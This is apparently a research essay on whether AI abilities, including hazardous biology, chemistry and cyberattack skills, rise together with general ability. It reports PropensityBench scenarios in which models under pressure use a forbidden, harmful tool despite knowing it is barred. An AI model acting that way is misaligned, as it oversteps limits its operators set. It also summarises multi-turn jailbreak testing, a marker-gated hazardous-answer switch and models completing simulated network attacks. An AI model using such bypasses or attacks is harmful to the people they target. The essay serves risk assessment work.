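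Suppose three models score 30, 50 and 70 percent on both coding and law. The two scores correlate perfectly across the models. Now suppose each round of coding practice raises a model's coding score by 10 points and lowers its law score by 2. Across successive versions of any one model, the correlation is −1. A researcher with only the three original models would see one dimension and could not detect the trade-off.

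Something similar happens in real models. As we saw, physics and mathematics scores correlate almost perfectly across models. But in *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on science questions and then on mathematics, and its science score fell from 38.3 percent after the first stage to 25.4 percent after the second. When they trained in the opposite order, the science score was 40.8 percent.

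### What each explanation predicts about training

Training experiments are more informative than correlations because they change one thing and measure the effect. The table shows how a model's score on a second test would change if training raised its score on the first by 10 points. In every row, the two tests have equal variance and correlate at 0.5 across models.

| Explanation | What training improves | Gain on the second test |
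|---|---|---|
| One common cause | The common cause | 10 |
| One common cause | A skill specific to the first test | 0 |
| Thomson's sampling model | All 500 abilities behind the first test, equally | 5 |
| Mutualism | The potential of one of the ten abilities | 1.9 |
| Developers improve each ability separately | One ability | 0 |

Under process overlap, the gain depends on whether the same bottleneck limits both tests, so there is no single predicted number. Two of the rows list the same predicted result, so a lack of transfer alone can't rule out a common cause. But large gains on unrelated tests would count against separate abilities.

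### Training on one domain and testing on others

Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Yang and colleagues took a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, and trained copies of it on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems ask who is lying and who is telling the truth. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

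| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Mathematics performance improved by about the same amount whatever subject the further training covered, while logic and puzzle performance improved much more from training on their own data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training, so further training of any kind helped it use what it had learned.

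Some of the gains may not involve reasoning. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The model started at about 10 percent, and training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6 percent, which is still worse than guessing. A model could improve that much just by learning to finish its answers in the required format.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tried to exclude this effect by training until scores stopped rising and by also using a larger model. They found much the same pattern across six domains. Mathematics, coding and science improved with training in other domains, whereas logic, predicting program output and reading tables mostly needed training data from their own domain. Even in mathematics and coding, easier tests gained much more from other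 domains than harder ones did.

Cheng and colleagues also found signs that training in mathematics mainly brings out what a model can already do. On competition problems, their trained 7-billion-parameter model did better than the original when each had a few attempts, but the advantage was gone by 64 attempts. On logic puzzles that the original had probably seldom seen, the trained model solved problems that the original did not. They also cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. A gain in mathematics after training on something else is therefore weak evidence for a common ability.

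Other studies find gains that are just as uneven:

- In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice on algorithmic tasks improved algebra by 29.1 percent and geometry by 22.3 percent. Practice on games improved algebra by 21.8 percent, although the model did poorly at the games themselves.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training raised puzzle scores from 9 percent to between 21 and 24 percent but made the models worse at coding.
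- *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes teaching models to revise a conclusion when its support is withdrawn. The skill improved reliably in the domain where they practiced it, and only sometimes in the other three.

Knowledge seems to transfer least. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026), a model became much better at predicting either medical text or Welsh, but its score on MMLU, a broad exam, stayed within half a point of the original 49.2 percent.

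### Agents that carry skills from one job to another

The results for agents range from almost no transfer to a great deal. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments, each training a 7-billion-parameter model in one of five simulated settings, such as an online shop, a household and a crafting game. The model's success rate rose by 15 to 65 points in the setting where it trained, while its average change across the other four ranged from −3 to +7 points. Averaged over all five experiments, the change in the other settings was about 8 percent of the gain in the training setting. Some individual transfers were much larger, as when training on search questions raised the shopping score from 29 to 47 percent and training in a grid world instead lowered it to 10 percent.

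Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, found more transfer in a much larger model, with 122 billion parameters. They trained it on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and calendars, none of which required software engineering. Its success rate rose from 10 to 27.5 percent on 40 new office tasks and from 20.5 to 26.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is too large to attribute to chance, since the trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed and failed only about 35 that the original had solved.

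The model also worked differently after training. It ran formal tests in 73 percent of its software attempts, up from 38 percent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. Ritchie and colleagues propose that office work and software both depend on choosing the right immediate goal, keeping track of what is known, sticking to the original requirements and checking the result. Process overlap would predict something similar, but they identified these four behaviors by studying cases where the trained model succeeded and the original failed.

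This result calls for caution because Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and they report a single training run with no comparison to training on software tasks. Before the reinforcement learning, they also had the model imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) shows that a teacher model can pass on its skill in mathematics even when the student practices only on coding or science questions. Part of the software gain might similarly have come from Kimi.

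*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports the most favorable result for a deep world. It trained a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. After training on terminal commands alone, the model's score rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on calls to other tools. The average gain in the three untrained domains was about two thirds of the gain on terminals. However, these gains began within the first ten training steps, which again suggests that training was partly bringing out abilities the model already had. The scores also measure how well the model predicts an environment, which is a different task from acting in it.

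### The case for a real general factor

Defenders of a general factor have good replies to much of this. In people, general factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, and the general factor predicts education and job performance. It usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores, well below the figures for most language models. Haznitrama and colleagues consider the single factor in their data strong evidence of a general ability. Defenders can also argue that one common cause is a simpler explanation than hundreds of abilities that happen to overlap by the right amount.

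Either one underlying ability or many separate ones could explain why language models improve so broadly with scale. Training models to predict more text, with more computing power, is the largest intervention developers have made, and it has improved the models at almost everything, including tasks that nobody had in mind. Defenders of a single ability can argue that this is hard to explain if every ability takes separate work. But web text covers law, medicine, programming and most other subjects, so training on more of it also gives a model practice at thousands of abilities at once.

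Weak transfer doesn't rule out a general factor either. Someone who practices one kind of puzzle for a month gets better at that puzzle without becoming more intelligent, and training a model on a few thousand logic problems may likewise improve its performance on logic problems and little else. A general ability might still exist and depend mainly on the model's original training. This defense is reasonable, but it implies that developers can improve particular abilities separately, which is inconsistent with the deep world in Epoch AI's sense.

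If training in one domain improves the others only by raising a single common ability, the gains in any two other domains should have the same ratio whichever domain is trained. In Yang and colleagues' results, logic training raised the mathematics score by 1.8 times as many points as the science score, while puzzle training raised the two about equally. This is only weak evidence against a single common ability, because each figure comes from one run and the mathematics score varied by 5 points between copies of the model that had barely begun training.

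Partial overlap between abilities currently fits the experiments best. Some habits, such as checking results, seem to help across many tasks, while logic puzzles, table reading and specialist knowledge depend much more on task-specific training. Nearly all of these experiments trained Qwen models in a single domain, and most of the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models trained on hundreds of kinds of task might transfer more between tasks, but the general factor in their scores would not show whether they do.

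## Do dangerous abilities rise with general ability?

Models that score higher on general benchmarks have usually also scored higher on tests of hazardous knowledge and cyberattack skill. Developers can weaken the link for knowledge by leaving hazardous text out of the training data. Models of similar general ability still differ widely in how willing they are to do something harmful.

### Hazardous knowledge and the general score

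*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. It gave each of 26 chat models a general score, the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU and BBH. It then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. WMDP leaves out anything too sensitive to publish.

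| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with general score | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

(The paper prints these figures as negative, because it scores every test for safety and so counts hazardous knowledge against a model. The compute figures rest on estimates for 21 of the models.)

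The WMDP tests correlate with the general score about as closely as an ordinary benchmark does, although they were not used to define it. The general score accounts for 70.8 percent of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, so a typical one correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84.

The correlations are so high partly because the models varied so widely in size. The smallest was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the largest included Mixtral 8x22B, which is more than 200 times its size. If the models' general scores had varied only a third as much, with the same straight-line relation and the same scatter around it, the correlation for cybersecurity would have fallen from 0.86 to about 0.5.

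Part of the link may also come from skill at taking tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at multiple-choice questions, without learning more biology.

Epoch AI's more recent correlations, discussed earlier, have a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of its page swaps the two numbers.) None of the categories covers hazards, so we can't use these figures to update Ren's results directly, but they suggest what correlation to expect if a test of hazardous abilities behaves like any other benchmark.

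As we saw, wide ranges of release dates raise these figures. The benchmarks also vary in how closely they follow Epoch AI's overall index. The median correlation with the index is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46, even though the index includes all of these benchmarks. A new test of a dangerous ability could fall anywhere in that range.

### Knowledge, resistance and severity

To misuse a model, someone needs it to have hazardous knowledge, agree to help, and give a usable answer. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured all three for 12 commercial models in biology and chemistry. They estimated hazardous knowledge from four-option questions, accounting for each question's difficulty. They measured resistance by having another model press the tested model over several turns to break its rules. Finally, they asked a separate set of questions and had a language model score how severe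 the answers were when the tested model complied.

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and resistance | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Resistance and severity | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

None of these correlations remains statistically significant after a correction for testing several pairs. With only 12 models, this is weak evidence about whether the links are real, but it does show that knowledge is a poor guide to resistance and severity. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same estimated knowledge, yet they score 90 and 60 out of 100 for resistance. Severity ranged only from 69 to 78, which leaves less variation for any other measure to predict.

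Jin and colleagues did not compute a score for general ability, but release dates are a rough substitute. The models they studied were released between March 2023 and August 2026, and in all three families with several models, the latest had more hazardous knowledge than the earliest. Within the Claude family, the estimates for biology and chemistry each fell once along the way.

Models that know more biology mostly know more chemistry too. The two estimates have a rank correlation of 0.70 across all 12 models and 0.98 across the eight non-Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest exception, ranking second in chemistry but ninth in biology.

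Anthropic's safeguards might explain part of this. The knowledge score is based only on the answers a model gives, and three of the four Claude models returned empty replies in 68 to 79 percent of the turns in the resistance test. Jin and colleagues think this points to a filter outside the model. If the filter also blocked some of the biology questions, the score would underestimate Claude's knowledge of biology. The differences could equally come from what Anthropic included in the training data.

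### Skill at cyberattacks

Answering questions about computer security is easier than carrying out an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore gives models practical tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, within a fixed limit on how much text the model can process. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

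AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models can complete doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI compares this with a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, based on data from the research organization METR. At those rates, task length grows about sixfold a year in cybersecurity and sevenfold in software.

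These similar rates are consistent with both skills depending on the same underlying improvements, but almost any two skills that developers improved over the same period would show parallel trends. The cyber estimate is also uncertain. In November 2025, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so these tasks can no longer measure the limit of its skill.

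Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skill is the most discussed case of a dangerous ability that apparently came from general progress. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, largely because of this skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in the skill over earlier models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post published the same day, Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for this and attributes the leap to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the same account.

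Independent tests confirm the skill but not its origin. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected one.

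Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Outsiders can't check it, however, and ordinary programming data probably contain many examples of security flaws and their fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides some support, having finished the same simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI also cites skeptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Two companies reaching a similar level at about the same time suggests that the skill doesn't depend on anything unique to one company's training. But both companies had worked hard on programming agents, so the cause could be progress in programming rather than general ability.

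The same system card contains some evidence that hazards do not all increase together. It describes Mythos Preview as more capable than its predecessors in chemistry and biology, but says its profile there is "effectively similar" for the purposes of Anthropic's overall risk assessment. The large gain in cyber skill therefore came without a comparable change in the assessed risk from chemical and biological weapons. But a risk assessment is much coarser than a test score. It also takes safeguards into account, and may not change until an ability passes some threshold.

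### Training without hazardous text

A correlation across existing models reflects how their developers chose to train them. Most of the models in Ren's sample probably learned from broad collections of web text, so the ones that learned more overall also learned more about hazards. Experiments that remove hazardous text from the training data can show whether dangerous abilities have to rise with general ability.

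O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data that differed only in how it was filtered. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of words linked to hazardous biology. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

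The filtered models scored at about chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. They then trained the filtered models for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still did not catch up with the unfiltered one. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

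This is strong evidence that hazardous knowledge can be separated from general ability, at least in models of this size. If Ren's sample had contained many filtered models, the correlation for biology would have been lower. But even the unfiltered model scored only about 50 percent on the public WMDP biology test, so the experiment removed a fairly modest amount of knowledge. The filtered models could still answer the questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search engine might regain much of what filtering removed.

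Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering training data works better or worse as models grow. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show real dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a harmless document may contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject.

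They measured the effect by estimating how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest token-filtered model, this was about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train it. When they removed whole documents instead, it was only about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest commercial models are so much bigger that the trend may not hold for them.

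Both experiments removed knowledge of a subject, which is easier to isolate than a skill. If Anthropic is right about where Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from, deleting every text about cyberattacks would leave much of that skill in place, because the model would still learn to program, reason and work through long tasks. Removing the skill by filtering might require a developer to give up some of the programming ability that customers pay for.

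### Why Beam scores low in chemistry

A released model that scored well on general tests but poorly on tests of hazardous knowledge would show that the two can diverge outside the laboratory. Beam, an open model that Reflection AI introduced in November 2026, looks like a candidate at first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that it scored 62.4 percent on WMDP's chemistry questions, near the bottom of the range of 58.6 to 78.2 percent for the models compared. With 408 questions, the gap of almost 16 points between Beam and the best model is too large to be due to chance.

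Filtering doesn't appear to be the reason. The report describes removing personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material before training, and mentions filters for particular harms as future work. Beam can't have refused to answer either, because the test only compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. The test gives a model no chance to reason before answering, which could put Beam at a disadvantage if it depends on reasoning more than the others do. Beam may also have learned less chemistry.

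Beam's results in biology don't fit the picture of a model with little hazardous knowledge:

| Test | Beam's score (percent) | Best score (percent) | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5 | 59.3 | 8 |
| Advanced biology research questions | 37.9 | 47.9 | 8 |
| Virology laboratory knowledge | 52.0 | 56.4 | Tied for 3 |
| Laboratory knowledge of human pathogens | 61.0 | 61.0 | 1 |

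First place in the last test means little, because the top five models are within one point of each other and the test has only 100 questions. Even so, Beam ranks higher on the two tests closest to biological hazards than on the two general ones. But it came eleventh on each of two multi-step biology tasks that involve software tools, so its lead in knowledge did not carry over to applying that knowledge. Judging the model by its chemistry score alone would have been misleading.

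Cybersecurity differs because Reflection AI says it excluded material on carrying out attacks from the training data, though this is hard to reconcile with the report's description of harm-specific filters as future work. Beam still solved 9 of 14 easy security tasks, about half of the medium ones, and the second-highest number of hard ones among the models tested. We would expect roughly this result if cyber skill comes largely from general programming ability. Without an unfiltered version of Beam for comparison, nobody can tell how much difference the exclusion made.

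### Ability and willingness

All of these tests measure what a model can do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) instead measures what a model does when given a dangerous ability. In each simulated scenario, the model has a task and two tools that could complete it. Its instructions forbid one tool and explain the harm it would cause. The permitted tool keeps returning errors, while up to 12 messages put the model under growing pressure, such as a deadline or a threatened financial loss. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool.

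The scores ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both were among the strongest models of their time. Across all the models tested, the correlation between this score and general ability was only about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues measured general ability by ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These ratings are an imperfect measure, since Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 between them and their own general score. If the errors in the ratings are unrelated to willingness, correcting for them would raise the correlation only to about 0.16.

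When asked directly, the models answered in more than 99 percent of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the behavior either. Small changes in presentation also had large effects. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8 to 59.3 percent, even though the tool's instructions still described the same harm.

A model's resistance to being tricked has no fixed relation to its ability. In Ren's 2024 sample, stronger models were somewhat easier to trick, with correlations between the general score and resistance of −0.28 to −0.43 for three kinds of attack. In Jin's more recent sample, models with more knowledge tended to resist better. The two studies used different attacks and measures of ability, but the opposite results suggest that resistance depends heavily on how much work developers put into it. In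 Jin's sample, the resistance scores of GPT models rose from 65 to 96 out of 100 over the period, while those of DeepSeek models rose only from 60 to 73.

Developers can even make a model's willingness to answer depend on a switch. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) presents an alternative to filtering in which a model keeps its hazardous knowledge but is trained to give hazardous answers only when a special marker opens its turn. The company running the model controls the marker, and a user who pastes it into a question gets a refusal. Such a model would score low on an ordinary test of hazardous knowledge even though it still has that knowledge, and anyone who found a way around the switch could get at it. Tests of dangerous abilities are therefore more informative when run on a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic used such a version for some of its risk evaluations of Mythos Preview.

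## Would dangerous abilities therefore appear together?

If dangerous abilities rise with general ability, they might all become usable at about the same time. If this claim, called *correlated emergence*, is true, developers will have to prepare for several kinds of misuse at once. The correlations support only part of it. Dangerous abilities will probably rise together over several generations of models, but they can still become usable years apart, and one can jump while the others hardly change.

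### Two tasks on one dimension

Suppose a single ability determines how well models do on two tasks, through the same S-shaped curve as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks. The tasks have difficulties of 1 and 3. The best model's ability starts at 0 and rises by 1 a year, which gives these success rates in percent:

| Year | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 5 |
| 1 | 50 | 12 |
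| 2 | 73 | 27 |
| 3 | 88 | 50 |
| 4 | 95 | 73 |

The models rank in the same order on both tasks, so the rank correlation is 1. Yet the best model reaches 50 percent on the harder task two years later than on the easier one. This delay is the difference in difficulty divided by the yearly rise in ability, neither of which affects the rank correlation. We can therefore use a common dimension to predict which task models will master first, but not when.

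Dangerous abilities could arrive closer together simply because progress has sped up. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the score rose 10.5 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 (130) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (140.5). It rose by the same amount between two unreleased models, from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November. Two abilities that become usable 10.5 points apart would have arrived eight months apart at the earlier pace and three months apart at the later one. The comparison is rough because it mixes released and internal models.

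Even the order in which abilities appear can depend on how reliable a model has to be. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, and some curves are much steeper than others. Suppose the second task had a difficulty of 2 and a curve four times as steep as the first task's. Models would reach 50 percent on the second task a year later than on the first, but 80 percent slightly earlier.

### Models with the same general score

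Real correlations are below 1, so models with equal general scores differ in their dangerous abilities. The rank correlation between scores on WMDP's biology questions and the general score was 0.875. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation, the general score accounts for 0.875², or about 77%, of the variance in biology scores. The other 23% remains among models with the same general score, so the standard deviation of their biology scores is √0.23, or about 48%, of the standard deviation across all models.

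That is enough for a model to have one dangerous ability without the other. Suppose scores in biology and cybersecurity both follow the general score this closely but are otherwise unrelated. Among models whose general score predicts a result exactly at the danger threshold in both subjects, a quarter would be above both thresholds, a quarter below both, and half above only one.

As we saw for cybersecurity, the link weakens when general scores vary less, as they do among the leading models. If these scores vary only 30 percent as much as in the full sample, they contribute 0.875 × 0.3, or 0.26, to the standard deviation of the biology scores. The scatter around the line is still 0.48, so the correlation becomes

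0.26 / √(0.26² + 0.48²) = 0.48

If scores are normally distributed, the model with the higher general score also has the higher biology score in 84 percent of random pairs of models from the full sample, but in only 66 percent of pairs from the leading group.

The general score is therefore a poor way to decide which of this year's best models knows the most about biological hazards. It is more useful for comparing models from different generations, because their scores cover a much wider range.

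### One jump, uneven gains

Claude Mythos Preview shows how unevenly abilities can change between two models. When one ability determines the success rates and the curves are equally steep, a stronger model gains the same amount on every task in log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures. The results that Anthropic reports for Mythos Preview and its predecessor do not follow this pattern:

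| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software flaws | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Second long virology task | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Virology questions | 0.483 | 0.574 | 0.37 |
| First long virology task | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The gain in cybersecurity was two to seven times as large as the gains in virology. Mythos Preview did worse than two older models on a fourth biological test, which involves evading the screening of DNA orders. These figures don't establish that the abilities are separate, because scores on different tests may rise at different rates as ability improves, and the long tasks award partial scores. But they show that a large gain in one dangerous area can come with small gains, or a loss, in another.

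### Small dimensions with large consequences

A dimension's share of the variance depends on how many of the chosen tests measure it, not on how much harm the ability could cause. Suppose a score matrix has 50 tests, two of which measure skill at cyberattacks. These two correlate at 0.8 with each other and not at all with the other 48. Their common component has an eigenvalue of 1.8, or 3.6 percent of the total variance, but it accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the two cyber tests.

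A researcher who keeps only enough components to explain 90 percent of the variance could easily discard the cyber component. An average of all 50 tests would hide it too. If a new model scored two standard deviations higher on both cyber tests and no higher on the rest, its average would rise by only 0.08 standard deviations.

The data of Ruan and colleagues contain a milder example. Programming tests weigh heavily in their second and third components, which together account for only about 17 percent of the variance. Yet when Ruan and colleagues predicted how well models would do as agents, they identified programming as the ability that drives success.

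### Abilities that need several skills at once

An ability can also appear abruptly when it depends on many steps that all have to work. Suppose a task has ten independent steps of equal difficulty, and the chance of completing each one follows the S-shaped curve above, starting at 50 percent:

| Year | Success on one step (percent) | Success on all ten (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 73 | 4 |
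| 2 | 88 | 28 |
| 3 | 95 | 62 |
| 4 | 98 | 83 |

Between years 2 and 3, success on one step rises by 7 percentage points and success on the whole task by 34. Small gains per step may also produce large gains on the whole task in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 of 10 attempts would require a success rate of 96.3 percent per step, and finishing 6 of 10 would require 98.4 percent. A gain of about two points per step would double the number of completed attacks.

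One weak skill can delay such an ability, which can then appear suddenly when that skill improves. If an attack needs five skills, and a model succeeds 95 percent of the time at four of them and 10 percent at the fifth, the attack works 8 percent of the time. Raising the fifth skill to 90 percent raises the attack's success rate to 73 percent, while the average across the five skills rises only from 78 to 94 percent.

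Anthropic's biological tests give an example of the early part of such a curve. In one trial, people with different levels of AI help wrote protocols for work with a difficult virus, and graders checked each one for 18 possible critical failures. The average fell from 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, the chance of avoiding all of them would have risen only from 0.03 to 0.7 percent. The chance would be 15 percent at an average of 1.8 failures, which Anthropic would consider notable, and 60 percent at an average of 0.5. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and the groups had only 10 and 12 people. Even so, counting only complete protocols would have hidden most of the progress.

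Some researchers argue that sudden gains come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying improvement is gradual. The ten-step example supports this view, since success on each step rises smoothly. But an attacker whose plan fails at step nine has still failed, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one for misuse. The gradual improvement still matters because developers can use it to make forecasts.

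### Can developers see the jump coming?

Ruan and colleagues tried to predict abrupt gains from a few components of ordinary benchmark scores. They first compute each model's component scores, S₁ to S₃, and then relate them to its error rate E on a harder task:

log(E / (1 − E)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Ruan and colleagues estimate the weights from weaker models and use them to predict stronger ones. Because the prediction uses benchmark scores instead of computing power, models from different developers can contribute to the same curve. This gives many more points around a sudden rise than one family of three to five models would. They found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are often enough.

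"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" reports that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly follow a smooth S-shaped curve. The researchers predicted the rise using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

These results are encouraging for early warning, but the stronger models already existed when Ruan and colleagues made the predictions. They published their fitted curves so that others could compare them with later models, which is a harder test.

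The method also requires a few successes before researchers can fit a curve. In year 0 of the ten-step example, 100 attempts would produce no successes about 90 percent of the time, so nobody could tell whether the ability was one year away or ten. Testing each step separately would help if researchers know what the steps are.

Even a good curve only predicts how well a model will do at a given level of general ability. To predict a date, a forecaster must also predict when a model will reach that level. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have expected later gains to take almost twice as long as they did. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning.

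Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 provide another test of forecasts from a single number. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after this stage. But it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's index. 机器之心 gives the numbers for four OpenAI models:

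| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3, so a forecast based on loss alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

The relation between loss and ability has also shifted over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心's account of their analysis, growth in Epoch index scores sped up much less.

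Benchmark scores should be better than loss for forecasting dangerous abilities, because they include the gains from reinforcement learning. But a new training method could also change how benchmark scores relate to a dangerous ability, so these forecasts are most reliable while training methods stay much the same.

### The order in which developers declared thresholds

Developers set thresholds for several dangerous abilities, and the dates on which models reached them show roughly whether the abilities appeared together. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology and chemistry in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and for cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

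Within the year, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the next cybersecurity level, Critical, for a new model, Astra. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

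EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that by November 17, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. Both models were rated Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biology and chemistry.

The three kinds of ability therefore reached High over about 16 months. Biology reached High first, but cybersecurity was the first to reach Critical. SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found mixed changes in biological ability from earlier models, with no distinct step up alongside the jump in AI research.

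Anthropic's announcements are harder to line up by date. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, its conclusions were:

| Ability | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident, but safeguards applied |
| Helping experts make new and far more destructive ones | Threshold not reached |
| Speeding up AI research dramatically | Threshold not reached, with less confidence than for any earlier model |

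Anthropic says its policy did not require it to restrict the model because of the model's cyber skill, so there is no declared date to compare with OpenAI's Critical rating.

By November, Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the AI-research threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions.

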